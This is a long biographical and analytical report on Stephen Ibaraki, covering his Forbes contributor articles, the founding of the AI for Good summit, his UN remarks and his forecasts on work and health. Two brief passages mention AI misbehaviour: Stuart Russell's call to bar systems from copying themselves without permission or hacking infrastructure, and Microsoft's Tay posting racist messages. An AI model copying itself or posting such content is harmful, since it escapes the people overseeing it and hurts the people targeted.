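# Stephen Ibaraki on artificial intelligence: the Forbes articles and the wider public record

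## Who Stephen Ibaraki is and what is known of the Forbes articles

Stephen Ibaraki is a Canadian technology investor, speaker and columnist who has spent much of his career in the computing industry's professional associations. He chairs REDDS Capital, a venture investment firm. Several biographies also call him the founder of AI for Good, a programme and yearly summit on using AI for social and development goals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has run it since 2017. Ibaraki wrote for the Forbes website from 2020 or earlier until at least January 2023 as a contributor, an outside writer who publishes under their own name.

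### Career

The longest account of Ibaraki's life is CIPS's *Stephen Ibaraki*, a profile on the website of the Canadian Information Processing Society (CIPS), the national association for computing professionals. It calls for some caution because Ibaraki led the society in 2007–08 and the text reads like a running log of announcements. The companion *Career Profile* (CIPS, 2026) says he built an AI computer at the age of ten, and cites in support an award committee that reportedly reviewed 200 pages of documents in 2005.

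The plainer entries are easier to believe. Ibaraki comes from British Columbia, worked for the computer company DataTech Systems, co-founded iGEN Knowledge Solutions in 2000, and retired from teaching computing in January 2005. CIPS made him one of its first fellows in 2006. His ITU profile adds that he once chaired the Practitioner Board of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the scientific society that gives the Turing Award, and describes him as founder and "chairman outreach" of the AI for Good summit. He has also sat on a committee that helps the Canadian government choose venture capital managers to fund. IEEE Systems Council's *Stephen Ibaraki* lists him as an industry ambassador for the council, which is part of the engineering association IEEE. Microsoft's *Stephen Ibaraki* confirms his twenty years in the company's Most Valuable Professional programme, a yearly award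 for people who share technical knowledge with its users.

Ibaraki wrote alongside this work. According to the *Career Profile*, the editor of the trade paper *Computing Canada* invited him to write editorials after the paper gave him its career award in 2005. When the paper closed its print edition, he moved to IT Business and IT World Canada. According to the same profile, those sites went private in about 2023, so much of his older writing is hard to find. Forbes, which had its own rules, was a much bigger platform than any of these.

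### How the Forbes contributor system works

Forbes opened its website to outside writers in 2010. Lewis DVorkin, the executive who designed the system, called it "incentive-based, entrepreneurial journalism", according to *Big Business* (2023), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article on the company. By 2023 Forbes had at least 2,000 contributors and about 200 people in its newsroom. Staff reporters work for Forbes under its editors, while contributors usually have another job and often write about the field they work in.

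Exposure attracted Forbes contributors more than money did. When CJR's *Will efforts at reinvention improve contributor networks?* (2018) appeared, Forbes had just promised every contributor at least $250 a month. Until then, about 60 percent had written for nothing. Josh Steimle, who ran a failing marketing agency when he started his Forbes column in 2013, credited his first post with about $3 million in later revenue. Figures on how much editing contributors received are rare, but Steimle said he wrote 164 articles in three years and got feedback from an editor about six times.

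One writer's memory is weak evidence about a network of thousands, but others describe something similar. Joshua Benton of the Nieman Journalism Lab, in a passage that Talking Biz News reprinted, called the contributors "barely vetted, unedited, expected to produce at quantity". Forbes set up a desk to review their work, but staff members told CJR in 2023 that they thought it inadequate. In a statement in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), the Forbes union accused management of still refusing stronger oversight. The union was in a dispute with the company and had reason to put this strongly. Still, Ibaraki's known articles date from these years, and it would be a mistake to assume that an editor had checked their claims as one would expect for a staff story.

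On conflicts of interest the written rules are strict, and they apply to contributors as well as staff. Newsday carried an Associated Press report in August 2026 that quotes them. Nobody may take compensation, privileges or favours from the people, companies or groups they cover. Writers must avoid "any real or perceived conflicts of interest or relationships at all" or raise them with an editor, and if the editor approves, the story itself has to disclose the tie to readers. (The occasion for the report was the departure of Forbes's own top editor, Randall Lane, who had reportedly accepted $6 million from the founder of a firm that produced rankings with the magazine.)

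Forbes has publicly enforced its guidelines against contributors at least once. *Forbes takes down article due to lack of disclosure* (Roush, 2019) reports that in March 2019 Forbes removed an article about a Pentagon cloud contract and ended its agreement with the writer, John Furrier. The article accused Oracle of a possible misinformation campaign against Amazon, and both companies were customers of Furrier's firm. Furrier stood by the story as accurate and said he had wanted to address the concerns but was unable to.

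That case shows why disclosure matters even if every sentence in an article is true. Someone who helps to run a programme, or sits on a society's board, knows it well and can get interviews that a reporter might not, but also has reasons to admire it. Readers can't allow for that connection if they take the writer for a Forbes reporter. Lane told CJR that readers could tell the difference, since Forbes labels contributors clearly. But Steimle found that conference hosts kept introducing him as a Forbes writer however often he corrected them.

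Forbes also sells space to companies through a separate programme called BrandVoice, whose articles carry a "brand contributor" tag. Nothing in the record suggests that Ibaraki's articles were part of it.

### The articles themselves

This report was written without the text of Ibaraki's Forbes articles. Its statements about them are based on their titles and on descriptions by people they feature.

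CIPS lists 25 titles with dates, from "Responsible AI Programs To Follow And Implement" on 26 December 2020 to a piece on the entrepreneur Uri Levine's new book on 17 January 2023. Nineteen came out in 2022. Six of the 25 have AI in the title. Two of these are about work at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency (one on AI ethics and start-ups, the other on a research centre's choice of ten outstanding AI projects). Another is about the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who had just won an ACM award. The titles without AI cover topics including quantum computing, biomedical engineering, chips, natural disasters and the metaverse.

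Almost all the titles are admiring. Nineteen of the 25 contain the word "top", as in "11 Top Experts: Quantum Top Trends 2023 And 2030". Many offer "deep insights" or "deep lessons" from a named prizewinner or institution. The typical piece was therefore probably a friendly interview or profile, but the titles alone aren't enough to confirm this, and they are even weaker evidence of what Ibaraki argued.

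Two subjects of the Forbes articles published descriptions of the pieces about them. MIT News has a short notice of the article on the Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab. CIPS dates the article to 22 June 2022. Professor Pattie Maes and three graduate students, Valdemar Danry, Joanne Leong and Pat Pataranutaporn, spoke to Ibaraki about their research. The notice quotes a sentence from the article in which Ibaraki praises "highly interdisciplinary work covering decades of MIT Lab pioneering inventions" and lists the fields it combines, from sensors and machine learning to brain-computer interfaces and neuroscience. The list includes human-computer interaction twice, a small slip that an editor would normally have caught.

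In the notice, MIT News calls Ibaraki a "Forbes reporter", which he was not. It elsewhere calls another outside writer, Lucio Ribeiro, a "Forbes contributor", so house style doesn't explain the error. Steimle's complaint about conference hosts evidently applies to university press offices too.

The other description comes from AirUCI, an environmental research centre at the University of California, Irvine. Its *Forbes article highlights Solutions That Scale* (2022) announces an article on Solutions That Scale, a partner programme that members of the centre helped to found. According to the announcement, the article describes the many ways in which the university leads the world in green technology, and features the researchers James Randerson and Jack Brouwer. The announcement does not name the writer, but its date, 22 December 2022, and its subject match a title on the CIPS list, so the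 identification is fairly safe. Neither notice mentions any criticism in the article, but a university would be unlikely to publicise criticism.

Ten of the 25 articles concern organisations with which Ibaraki had standing ties. Four are about people whom IEEE had honoured, and his video interviews had been appearing with IEEE since July 2020. Three are about ACM, two of them on its award winners and one an interview with its new president. According to CIPS, Ibaraki served on ACM's Practitioner Board from October 2020 to 2022. Another three cover the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's student technology competition, or its junior version, and Microsoft had given Ibaraki an award every year since 2006. Two more articles may belong in this group, because their titles feature the Terasaki Institute, a biomedical research body that has a profile of him, *Stephen Ibaraki*, on its website. The profile alone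 doesn't prove that he held a position there when he wrote the articles.

None of this shows that Ibaraki broke a rule. Forbes lets writers cover organisations they have ties to if an editor agrees and the article discloses the tie, and his articles may well have disclosed it. But readers should look for that disclosure before treating any of the ten as an outsider's judgement.

A few Forbes articles are easy to credit to Ibaraki by mistake. CIPS links to an April 2019 article, "Is Financial Services Ready For Broad 5th Machine Age Technology Adoption?", without naming its author. It appeared on the Forbes page of Cognitive World, a think tank, and CogWorld's *Stephen Ibaraki* lists him as a member. CIPS in one place describes the article as reporting on his work. It may be by him or about him. Neil Sahota, an AI writer, has also mentioned Ibaraki in his own Forbes articles. Ibaraki wrote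 the foreword to Sahota's 2019 book.

It is unclear whether Ibaraki still contributes to Forbes. The CIPS list of titles stops in January 2023, but the profile notes "minimal reporting" from 2021 on, so the gap is weak evidence that he stopped. *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers* (Brooker, 2025) reports that Forbes ended the contracts of dozens of contributors in December 2025 and told the rest that it expected at least two articles a month. Forbes said the departed writers' articles would stay online.

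### The $100 trillion claim

Ibaraki's biographies often credit him with an effect on $100 trillion of investment. By comparison, the *Career Profile* quotes a figure of just over $70 trillion for global GDP, in a passage about one of the councils he founded. Besides CIPS and Microsoft, the claim appears in IT World Canada's *Stephen Ibaraki*, in the events company Terrapinn's speaker biography, *Stephen Ibaraki*, and in *Stephen Ibaraki* from The Garibay Institute, a public diplomacy institute where he is a director. The wording varies more than one would expect of a measured quantity.

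| Source | Date of wording | "Engagements" | Verb | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPS | November 2019 | 100+ in the year | impacting | $10 trillion in sustainable investments |
| CIPS | April 2020 | 300+ | guiding | $90+ trillion in "disruptive innovation" investments and $10+ trillion in sustainable ones |
| CIPS | August 2020 | 300+ a year | impacting | $100+ trillion in sustainable investments |
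| IT World Canada | undated | 300+ | impacting | $100+ trillion in sustainable investments |
| Terrapinn | undated | 5,000+ a year | impacting | $100 trillion in sustainable investments |
| Microsoft | undated | 6,000+ a year | impacting | $100 trillion, of no stated kind |
| The Garibay Institute | undated | none given | has shaped | over $100 trillion in sustainable investments |

No version of the claim comes with a method, a source or a list of investments, and the numbers don't look calculated. From 2019 to 2020 the claimed number of engagements tripled and the claimed amount of money grew tenfold. The engagements then rose to 6,000 a year, about sixteen a day, while the amount of money stayed the same. In the spring of 2020 only a tenth of the total was described as "sustainable", but by August all of it was.

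The April 2020 figure probably combines the assets managed by companies represented at the Fintech Ideas Festival with the $10 trillion of sustainable investment from 2019. Ibaraki was the founding chair of a technology advisory council for the festival, a private summit for the heads of financial companies. CIPS describes the chief executives involved as "representing nearly US $100 Trillion in managed assets", while another passage in the same profile gives the total as more than $90 trillion. Adding the $10 trillion produces almost exactly the April 2020 figure. This is an inference, since no biography explains the sum, but it fits better than any other available explanation.

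The $100 trillion figure, if correct, measures the size of the companies whose leaders attended the summit, by the assets they manage. Those assets are mostly other people's money, such as pension savings and investment funds, and a talk to chief executives about blockchain doesn't change where that money is invested. CIPS makes the stronger claim that these executives invested in all the technologies and start-ups Ibaraki had identified in 2015, but it names no investments and gives no amounts. Even if they did, a bank's spending on new technology is very small compared with the assets it manages. On a modest reading, Ibaraki advised a gathering of very large financial firms, which is a real credential but doesn't show that he influenced how $100 trillion was invested.

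## The AI for Good summit and the governance of AI

The claim that Ibaraki founded AI for Good is easier to check than the one about $100 trillion, because the ITU published committee lists, a programme and a long report on the first summit. These documents show that he helped organise it from the start, but not that he founded it alone. At least two other people have a similar claim.

### Who founded the summit

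Ibaraki gave his own account in AI Time Journal's *AI for Sustainable Development*, an interview from the Covid pandemic. He said he introduced AI into the UN in 2015, before member states had approved the 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. In May 2016 he talked to the ITU about the need for AI that served those goals, and he made the case at ITU conferences later that year. By his account, this led to the first summit, in Geneva in June 2017.

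He cited a 2017 IT World Canada article, *The summit of AI for social good*, as support. It identifies two of the conferences, ITU Telecom World and the academic meeting Kaleidoscope, and mentions a briefing he gave at UN headquarters in April 2017. But Ibaraki blogged for IT World Canada, so the article isn't much of an independent check. It also describes his part more modestly, as supporting the ITU and XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs technology competitions, in "connecting the dots to global authorities in AI".

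The ITU's account of how the summit began does not mention Ibaraki. Its Secretary-General, Bogdan-Martin, wrote in *For the responsible and inclusive development of AI now* (2023) that the ITU and its partner UN agencies started the summit. That account also omits XPRIZE, which the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) names as co-organiser. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, which went online in 2019, also names the ITU and the XPrize Foundation as the organisers. In *AI Trends and SDGs*, a briefing he gave the week after the summit, Ibaraki credited the ITU, XPRIZE and more than 20 UN agencies, and claimed no credit for himself.

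AI Commons, a group that XPRIZE's Amir Banifatemi co-founded, gives a rival account. It traces the summit to an AI prize that XPRIZE designed in 2015 and to a meeting between the leaders of XPRIZE and the ITU, and it dates the summit's foundation to early 2016, some months before Ibaraki's conversation with the ITU. Leonardo/ISAST's *Amir Banifatemi* credits Banifatemi with initiating the AI for Good movement, and Falling Walls' *Amir Banifatemi* calls him co-founder and curator of the summit. IVECF's *Mr. Reinhard Scholl* describes Scholl, a senior ITU official, as another co-founder, who ran AI for Good from 2017 to 2023. These are speaker biographies much like Ibaraki's and are no better as evidence.

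In 2017 the steering committee members were Banifatemi, Scholl and Ibaraki. Ibaraki also chaired the outreach committee, whose deputies included Elim Kay, a managing partner at Ibaraki's firm, and Neil Sahota, then at IBM. Banifatemi chaired the programme committee, and Ibaraki was not on it. The summit programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists Ibaraki as moderator of the welcome session. A year later, ITU's *Committees* lists Fred Werner of the ITU as the third steering committee member and Ibaraki as a member of the programme and outreach committees.

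"Founder" is therefore fair if it means that Ibaraki was one of the few people who set up the first event, but misleading if it suggests that he created the programme, which the ITU hosted and ran with XPRIZE. His biographies have used both senses. In January 2023 his CIPS biography used "Founder Chair Outreach", which the committee lists support if it means the first chairman of outreach. His IEEE Systems Council profile has the broader "Founder UN ITU AI for Good".

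The beginning of Ibaraki's account remains undocumented. He didn't say in the interview which UN body he addressed in 2015, and his word is the only evidence linking his 2016 talks to the decision to hold a summit. He and XPRIZE may both be right about their own roles, because an agency as large as the ITU can have several such conversations in one year.

### Aiming AI at the development goals

The summit was meant to start from problems that governments had already agreed to solve and identify where AI could help. Ibaraki took this approach to the goals in his June 2017 briefing. For poverty, he suggested using neural networks to map poor areas from satellite images, because surveys on the ground are slow and sometimes dangerous. For health, he suggested automated diagnosis in remote regions, and for education, methods for finding which parts of a large programme cause an improvement.

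This gives developers a list of problems that the market might not choose. Peter Lee of Microsoft acknowledged at the summit that industry may develop commercially valuable applications quickly and leave socially valuable ones behind. But the list is awkward to work with; Chaesub Lee, who ran the ITU's standards work, observed that AI is a general technology, while each goal has its own ministries and UN agencies.

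The ITU's report on the summit describes dozens of projects but gives measured results for only a few. One is an MIT project that tried to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors had been able to react only after its biggest symptom, a steep fall in blood pressure, had begun. Antoine Blondeau, the chairman of an AI company, said the system gave 30 minutes' warning across 6,000 patients, which helped to prevent sepsis in 91 percent of cases.

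That number calls for caution because it comes from a speaker's summary, with no comparison group or count of false alarms. It would be less surprising if it meant the share of predictions that were correct rather than the share of patients who avoided sepsis, which would be a very different achievement. The project also depended on hospital data, which the poorest places often lack.

A prototype from Uganda fit the goals more closely. Pulse Lab Kampala, a UN data laboratory, built software that turned radio broadcasts in Ugandan English, Acholi and Luganda into text that analysts could search for topics relevant to development. The ITU's report includes no results for the prototype.

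The satellite idea also had practical problems. Lars Bromley of UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis service, said that eight hours of automated classification might produce 80 percent of an answer, which an analyst then had to clean up. His service gave the job to a person nine times out of ten. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, but Bromley's account shows that Ibaraki's examples were far from routine use when he presented them.

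### What Ibaraki asked of the UN

On 11 October 2017 Ibaraki spoke in New York to a joint meeting of the UN Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. The official programme lists him as one of several panellists (United Nations, 2017). Another panellist, David Hanson of Hanson Robotics, brought a humanoid robot called Sophia.

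There are two UN accounts of the meeting. United Nations' *The Future of Everything* (2017), an informal summary by the chairs, says Ibaraki acknowledged that AI might pick up human biases and therefore asked for international standards and codes of conduct based on accountability, responsibility and transparency. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology had presented the same three principles at the Geneva summit, which may be where he got them. He also called the UN the perfect vehicle for making AI a tool for global good. The press record, United Nations' *Entrepreneur Urges Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Benefit of All in Second Committee*, adds that he encouraged governments to consider liability rules and open partnerships. Neither account reports that he asked for a treaty, a regulator or a ban.

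Most of the address was about benefits. Ibaraki said AI would add $16 trillion to GDP by 2030, and according to the press record he also predicted a 55 percent gain in GDP from AI between 2017 and 2030. The two figures are inconsistent, because world GDP is somewhat above $70 trillion and $16 trillion is nearer a fifth of that than a half. The 55 percent was probably a share of the gains, which either he or the note-taker misstated as a gain in GDP.

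His June briefing has more on governance, though much of it surveys other people's proposals. He described the European Parliament's call for liability rules and an ethical code for robotics, the ACM's seven principles for transparent algorithms, and the IEEE's work on a code of conduct. He mentioned Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots and *The Economist*'s objection to it, but didn't choose between them. He clearly endorsed international standards, cooperation and professionalism among people who work in computing. Professional societies are the natural bodies to write codes of conduct, so he was in effect recommending a larger role for organisations he belonged to.

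His weakest moment in New York came in the discussion, when the delegate from Mauritius asked how the gains would reach the poor and how everyone would get access to the technology. Ibaraki replied that Africa would see the greatest growth and that the access problem would eventually solve itself, since AI would probably appear in all devices. His answer had some basis, since technology does get cheaper and spread, but AI in every device doesn't help someone who has no device or connection. An ITU delegate at the same meeting had asked how to reach universal, affordable internet access by 2020, and Ibaraki recommended public-private partnerships and more outreach from the UN. In 2023 Bogdan-Martin said 2.7 billion people were still offline.

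### The objection that social problems need social solutions

Rita Kimani, who spoke after Ibaraki on the panel, questioned whether robots would make any difference to small farmers in Kenya. Padmanabhan Anandan of Adobe Research India had made a more general objection at the Geneva summit, arguing that social problems need social means. He quoted the scholar Kentaro Toyama's view that technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity". If that is right, a diagnostic app helps a clinic that already has nurses and medicine far more than it helps a district that its government has neglected. Worse, a technical project can become an excuse, as in the example participants in New York gave of inventing vacuum cleaners for the oceans instead of finding a political solution to the pollution.

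The best reply came from the work of Kimani's own company, FarmDrive, which began by asking farmers what held them back and found that many couldn't get credit. They had no smartphones, so they sent messages to FarmDrive from basic mobile phones. The company used simple revenue data to estimate the risk of lending to each farmer, which let lenders design suitable loans. The obstacle was partly missing information, which a computer system can supply.

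So the objection is strong where the obstacle is political and weaker where people lack information or expertise. It also matters who chooses the problem. Moustapha Cissé, then at Facebook, contrasted the attention that self-driving trucks received in the United States with the neglect of whitefly, a pest of cassava. He said that detecting whitefly and improving harvests could help about 30 million Ugandans.

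The UN's figures don't show how often AI projects get this right, because they mostly measure activity. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI for Good Summit 2025*, reports that a UN survey found 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies and a need for more work on clean water and sanitation, among other goals. That gap may be an oversight, or it may exist because clean water depends mainly on pipes and public budgets, which would be Anandan's point again.

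### From applications to governance

The summit has broadly moved from showing applications to discussing rules, as people often say, but the first summit already had sessions on privacy and ethics, one of which recommended model laws that countries could adopt. There was no agreement on rules, however. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington argued that any fixed set would quickly fall behind the technology. An observer whom Otjacques quotes concluded that it was "too early to formulate definitive guiding principles", and expected working groups to draft the first UN-backed ones. Ibaraki, who had helped to organise the summit, went slightly further four months later by asking for codes of conduct.

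In 2021, 193 countries adopted a global agreement on AI ethics through UNESCO. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) then made the question urgent. The ITU held its first Governance Day on 29 May 2024, with 45 ministers or their representatives and 25 regulators. In Digital Watch's *From principles to implementation* (2024), an automatic transcript of the closing session, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, recalled that the event had begun as a "solution summit". He said people had since become much more afraid of AI, so the discussions now also covered guardrails.

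Lamanauskas argued against waiting for treaties, because technology would overtake them, and put technical standards at the centre of the ITU's work. The agency had about 220 AI standards finished or in development. Not everyone at the summit thought this was enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* that enforceable ways to stop people from building unsafe AI were severely lacking. He wanted standards to require mathematical proof that a system would not take certain actions, such as copying itself without permission or hacking critical infrastructure. ITU standards fall well short of this because they are voluntary unless governments write them into law.

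Ibaraki had left the steering committee by 2018, and the ITU's positions are not his. He and the ITU agree on standards and transparency but clearly differ on access. Bogdan-Martin treats the divide between people with and without the internet as a policy matter. In 2023 she made inclusion the first of her four governance issues, alongside social inequality, transparency and data.

By 2025 the gathering was far larger than the 500 people of 2017. ITU (2025) reported over 11,000 participants from 169 countries, although this figure includes people at a separate UN meeting on the information society in the same week and venue. Ministers and officials discussed governance with other participants, and the ITU released a database of AI standards and guidance on verifying images and video. At the 2026 summit, Bogdan-Martin told GZERO Media (2026), in an interview presented with Microsoft, that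 it was time to move "from principles to practice". The ITU had announced almost the same aim for 2024, which suggests the move is slow.

The UN has opened a separate forum for governance, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. General Assembly President Baerbock spoke at its launch in September 2025 (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day before that year's AI for Good summit. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance (L'Orient Today, 2026, *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future*). AI for Good continues alongside the Dialogue as a place for demonstrations, training and standards.

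## Interviews and forecasts on work, health and superintelligence

Outside Forbes, Ibaraki has worked mostly as an interviewer. CIPS counts more than 1,000 conversations with leaders since the 1980s, in a series that runs on donated time and money. The interviews have appeared with CIPS, ACM, IEEE and IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. Guests include the physicist Roger Penrose, Alphabet's chairman John Hennessy and David Beasley, then head of the World Food Programme. Ibaraki has also hosted for The Brand Called You (TBCY), an online interview series, where his guests have included Jane Metcalfe, a co-founder of *Wired*, and a lawyer who specialises in private wealth.

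Most of these interviews are recordings, but IT World Canada printed long extracts from a few. Two of those, with the computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Peter Norvig, give a fair idea of how Ibaraki questions a guest.

### How he interviews

Domingos spoke to Ibaraki in 2015, shortly after he and a doctoral student, Abe Friesen, had won the top paper prize at a large AI conference. Their algorithm, RDIS, is a method of optimisation, which means finding the values of many variables that give the best result. Domingos's examples included choosing the shape of an aircraft and placing sensors to catch an epidemic early. RDIS breaks a problem into smaller ones, solves each and combines the answers, which reduces the number of combinations to search. For example, twenty variables that can each take ten values have 10²⁰ combinations, but if they fall into two independent groups of ten, each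 group has only 10¹⁰.

In his introduction to IT World Canada's *Top researcher Pedro Domingos on leading his team to win the top*, Ibaraki wrote that RDIS had performed tasks up to 10 billion times more accurately than earlier methods. He then asked Domingos about its performance, which he called "the magical part". Domingos, more cautiously, said the spectacular gains come when a problem can be split up, and that not every problem can. Ibaraki also asked about the algorithm's limits, and Domingos replied that it was "not a silver bullet".

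Ibaraki's questions got easier when the interview turned to AI in general. He asked what robots would look like by 2020 and whether AI might be a "pivotal point in our history". Domingos expected an explosion of new kinds of robot, including self-driving cars. He thought machine learning would do a lot to solve global problems over the next 10 to 20 years, but that technology wouldn't solve them alone. He also said that deep networks, the kind of AI behind most of today's systems, couldn't yet reason or plan. Neither man mentions lost jobs, bias or accidents in the printed extracts. The omission of jobs is strange, because Domingos did think that machines would replace white-collar workers, and Ibaraki reported that prediction in a column a year later.

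In *Google's Peter Norvig*, a 2016 interview for IT World Canada, Ibaraki asked Norvig about the controversy over warnings by Elon Musk and others that AI could become a threat to humanity. Norvig, a co-author of the leading AI textbook and then a research director at Google, answered that AI systems are tools that people build and control. He added that he was glad people were thinking ahead about how the technology could go wrong.

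The obvious next question was whether people would stay in control, since Musk worried about exactly that and Norvig's answer assumed they would. Ibaraki instead asked which ideas and start-ups might disrupt three or more industries. He came near the subject once more, when he mentioned the idea that gene editing and machine learning were two lines of development in something like evolution. Norvig said he just thought of it as a tool, and Ibaraki moved on to gene editing. The extracts don't contain a tougher exchange, but the full recording, which ACM published, may.

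The interview is better on technical disagreements, which Ibaraki knew the field well enough to ask about. He asked Norvig about Domingos's hope for a single "master algorithm" that would unite the five main schools of machine learning. Norvig said he would put less emphasis on combining them and would be happy with a toolbox of five separate tools.

A third IT World Canada piece, *Google’s Jeff Dean on the benefits of large-scale deep learning for building*, is a column promoting a free talk by Dean, a senior Google engineer, in July 2016. The opinions in it are Ibaraki's, though the title suggests an interview with Dean. Ibaraki calls AI "a must for existence" for businesses and tells them to embrace it.

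Later interviews are less well documented. The Japanese media scholar Toshie Takahashi described hers in a blog post, *Interviewed by Stephen Ibaraki, ACM* (2019). The interview lasted over 40 minutes and covered her childhood, her research on AI's social effects and her thoughts on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. She thanked Ibaraki for his "great support" but didn't record what she had told him. In 2026 Ibaraki interviewed Jason Moore, who develops AI agents for analysing medical data at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center. The interview's page, *Interviews with leading business and IT experts*, has a biography of Moore and a link to the video but no transcript.

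### Jobs that must "change or fail"

Ibaraki made his boldest forecast about work in 2016, when he wrote in IT World Canada's *AoE*, short for "the AI of everything", that AI was creating a "digital quake" in which "80 percent of companies and jobs will need to change or fail". The column is partly an advertisement for the Fintech Ideas Festival of January 2017, whose technology council he chaired. He gave no source for the figure and no deadline. His introduction to the Norvig interview gives a slightly different version, in which more than 80 percent of jobs and enterprises will change by 2030 or fail.

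The 2030 date makes the forecast easier to test, but the word "or" makes it too easy to fulfil. Jobs that disappear and jobs that survive with new duties both count, so the forecast is wrong only if more than about a fifth of jobs and companies survive to 2030 unchanged. Almost any job changes in some way over fourteen years, so on this reading the forecast was almost certain to come true. If Ibaraki meant that 80 percent of companies and jobs would disappear unless they took up AI, the forecast is very bold. To test that version, someone would have to follow the companies that ignored AI and count how many closed because of it.

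He offered some support in a sequel, IT World Canada's *AoE*, Part Two, where he cited the consultancy McKinsey for the claim that AI could automate 58 percent of US jobs once it handled language as well as an average person. He seems to have misread the estimate. McKinsey's 2015 figures were for work activities, and it thought that technology could fully automate very few occupations. A bookkeeper who no longer has to type in invoices, for example, may well keep the job.

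The sequel also reprints five "megatrends" that Domingos had sent to Ibaraki. One is that machines would replace white-collar as well as blue-collar workers, and that physical dexterity, common sense and "integrative intelligence" would be the hardest to replace. Another, that scientific discovery would be automated, has held up very well, since AI systems now prove famous open conjectures in mathematics. The predictions are Domingos's, but Ibaraki deserves credit for spreading them among bankers and software engineers in 2016.

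Ibaraki had cited Erik Brynjolfsson's book *The Second Machine Age* in his column as a sign of AI's importance. In a later study of AI's effect on jobs, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount.

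The harm seems to fall on people trying to enter exposed occupations. In France, at least, employers appear to be hiring fewer beginners in these occupations without cutting their workforce as a whole. That fits the "change" half of Ibaraki's forecast much better than the "fail" half. This is a limited test, because neither result covers company failures, 2030 is still more than three years away, and exposed occupations include a lot of software work, where higher interest rates may also have cut hiring. But for a forecast of mass failure to hold, the effects would have to be far larger and reach experienced workers.

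Ibaraki said little in 2016 about what workers should do. He came closer in an interview with a Danish network of business leaders before speaking at its summit (Andersen, 2021, *He teaches governments and leaders to use AI to create a better*), though he addressed his advice to employers. He sensibly advised companies to set up innovation centres, plan how they would attract and develop talent, and work with local schools and colleges on the skills they needed. Of businesses that didn't plan for the new technologies, he said "you won't survive", this time without giving a percentage.

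The 2016 column did better as a guide to which companies and products to watch. Ibaraki named OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old, and put Nvidia first in his list of chip makers. He also expected digital assistants to reach everyone, and more than a billion people now use AI. But the same passages name dozens of other things, including the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft had already shut down after it began posting racist messages, so a reader in 2016 could not have told from the column which names mattered most.

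### Health care and the pandemic

The Covid pandemic gave Ibaraki a new reason to expect rapid change. In an interview with AI Time Journal, which CIPS dates to 24 August 2020, he said that changes people had expected by 2030 were now "taking 4 years rather than 10". Counted from 2020, that means by 2024, so it should be possible to check the forecast.

He expected the arrival of "Smart Humanity" and "Society 5.0", a Dutch and a Japanese label for a future in which digital technology serves people's needs. This is hard to test because no clear point marks when a country has reached Society 5.0. His example from medicine is more concrete. He said the digital integration of health care expected by 2030 was "happening today", and mentioned telemedicine, disinfection robots and the use of AI to track cases. He was partly right, because lockdowns had moved many doctors' appointments online within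 weeks. But he didn't say whose expectations for 2030 he meant, so there is no baseline for the claim that ten years of progress had arrived early.

Speaking to Andersen the following March, he added the example of the Covid vaccine, which had taken a year instead of the usual ten. It is a fair example of speed, but a poor basis for a general forecast because few other technologies are developed under such conditions. Scientists could build on years of research on related viruses, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and companies ran stages of testing in parallel that they would usually run one after another.

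Ibaraki also predicted in 2020 that the lessons of Covid would make society more inclusive and less unequal. He gave no date or measure for this, and said little about how it would happen. Online lessons and remote appointments could help people who live far from a school or clinic, but only if they have an internet connection. A delegate from Mauritius had raised this problem with him at the UN three years earlier.

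Ibaraki also said that AI gives deeper insight into nutrition, sleep, security and "every aspect of our lives", and he cited two books as proof. He had written the foreword to one, Neil Sahota's *Own the AI Revolution*. The other was a forthcoming book on Smart Humanity, and according to CIPS, its publisher had invited him the month before to write the foreword.

He had access to better standards of evidence than this. CIPS lists him as a vice-chairman, from 2018, of a group that the ITU and the World Health Organization set up to create open benchmarks for medical AI, which define in advance what counts as success. He also recommended to Andersen's readers a World Economic Forum list of expected 2025 adoption rates for more than 15 technologies, a forecast that people can check afterwards.

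Most of his own forecasts from this period cannot be tested in this way. He told Andersen that the next ten years would bring more change than the past 10,000. Those 10,000 years include writing, cities, modern medicine and most of the history of farming, and there is no agreed way to compare the amount of change in the two periods. The publicity for his talks was even less precise. An invitation from April 2020 included the line "the next six months will determine the future of the world". The notice for a talk that August repeated the sentence with the six-month period unchanged.

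Ibaraki's remarks at a UN briefing in April 2017, before the first AI for Good summit, have held up better. He said that AI's effects would be profound and were "happening faster than most people expect", according to a report for IT World Canada by his business partner, Dave O'Leary. The statement was vague, but he was right about the direction, and few people in 2017 expected AI to be where it is now.

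### Generative AI and superintelligence

Most public argument about AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 has been about generative AI, but no argued view of Ibaraki's on the subject has come to light. The closest is a speaker biography from April 2023, reproduced by CIPS, which credits AI for Good with driving business solutions "such as generative AI (BingAI, Microsoft Azure OpenAI, GPT4-5)" across the UN's development goals. Two of the three are Microsoft products. The third apparently includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The passage is promotional and contains no opinion on what these systems do well or badly.

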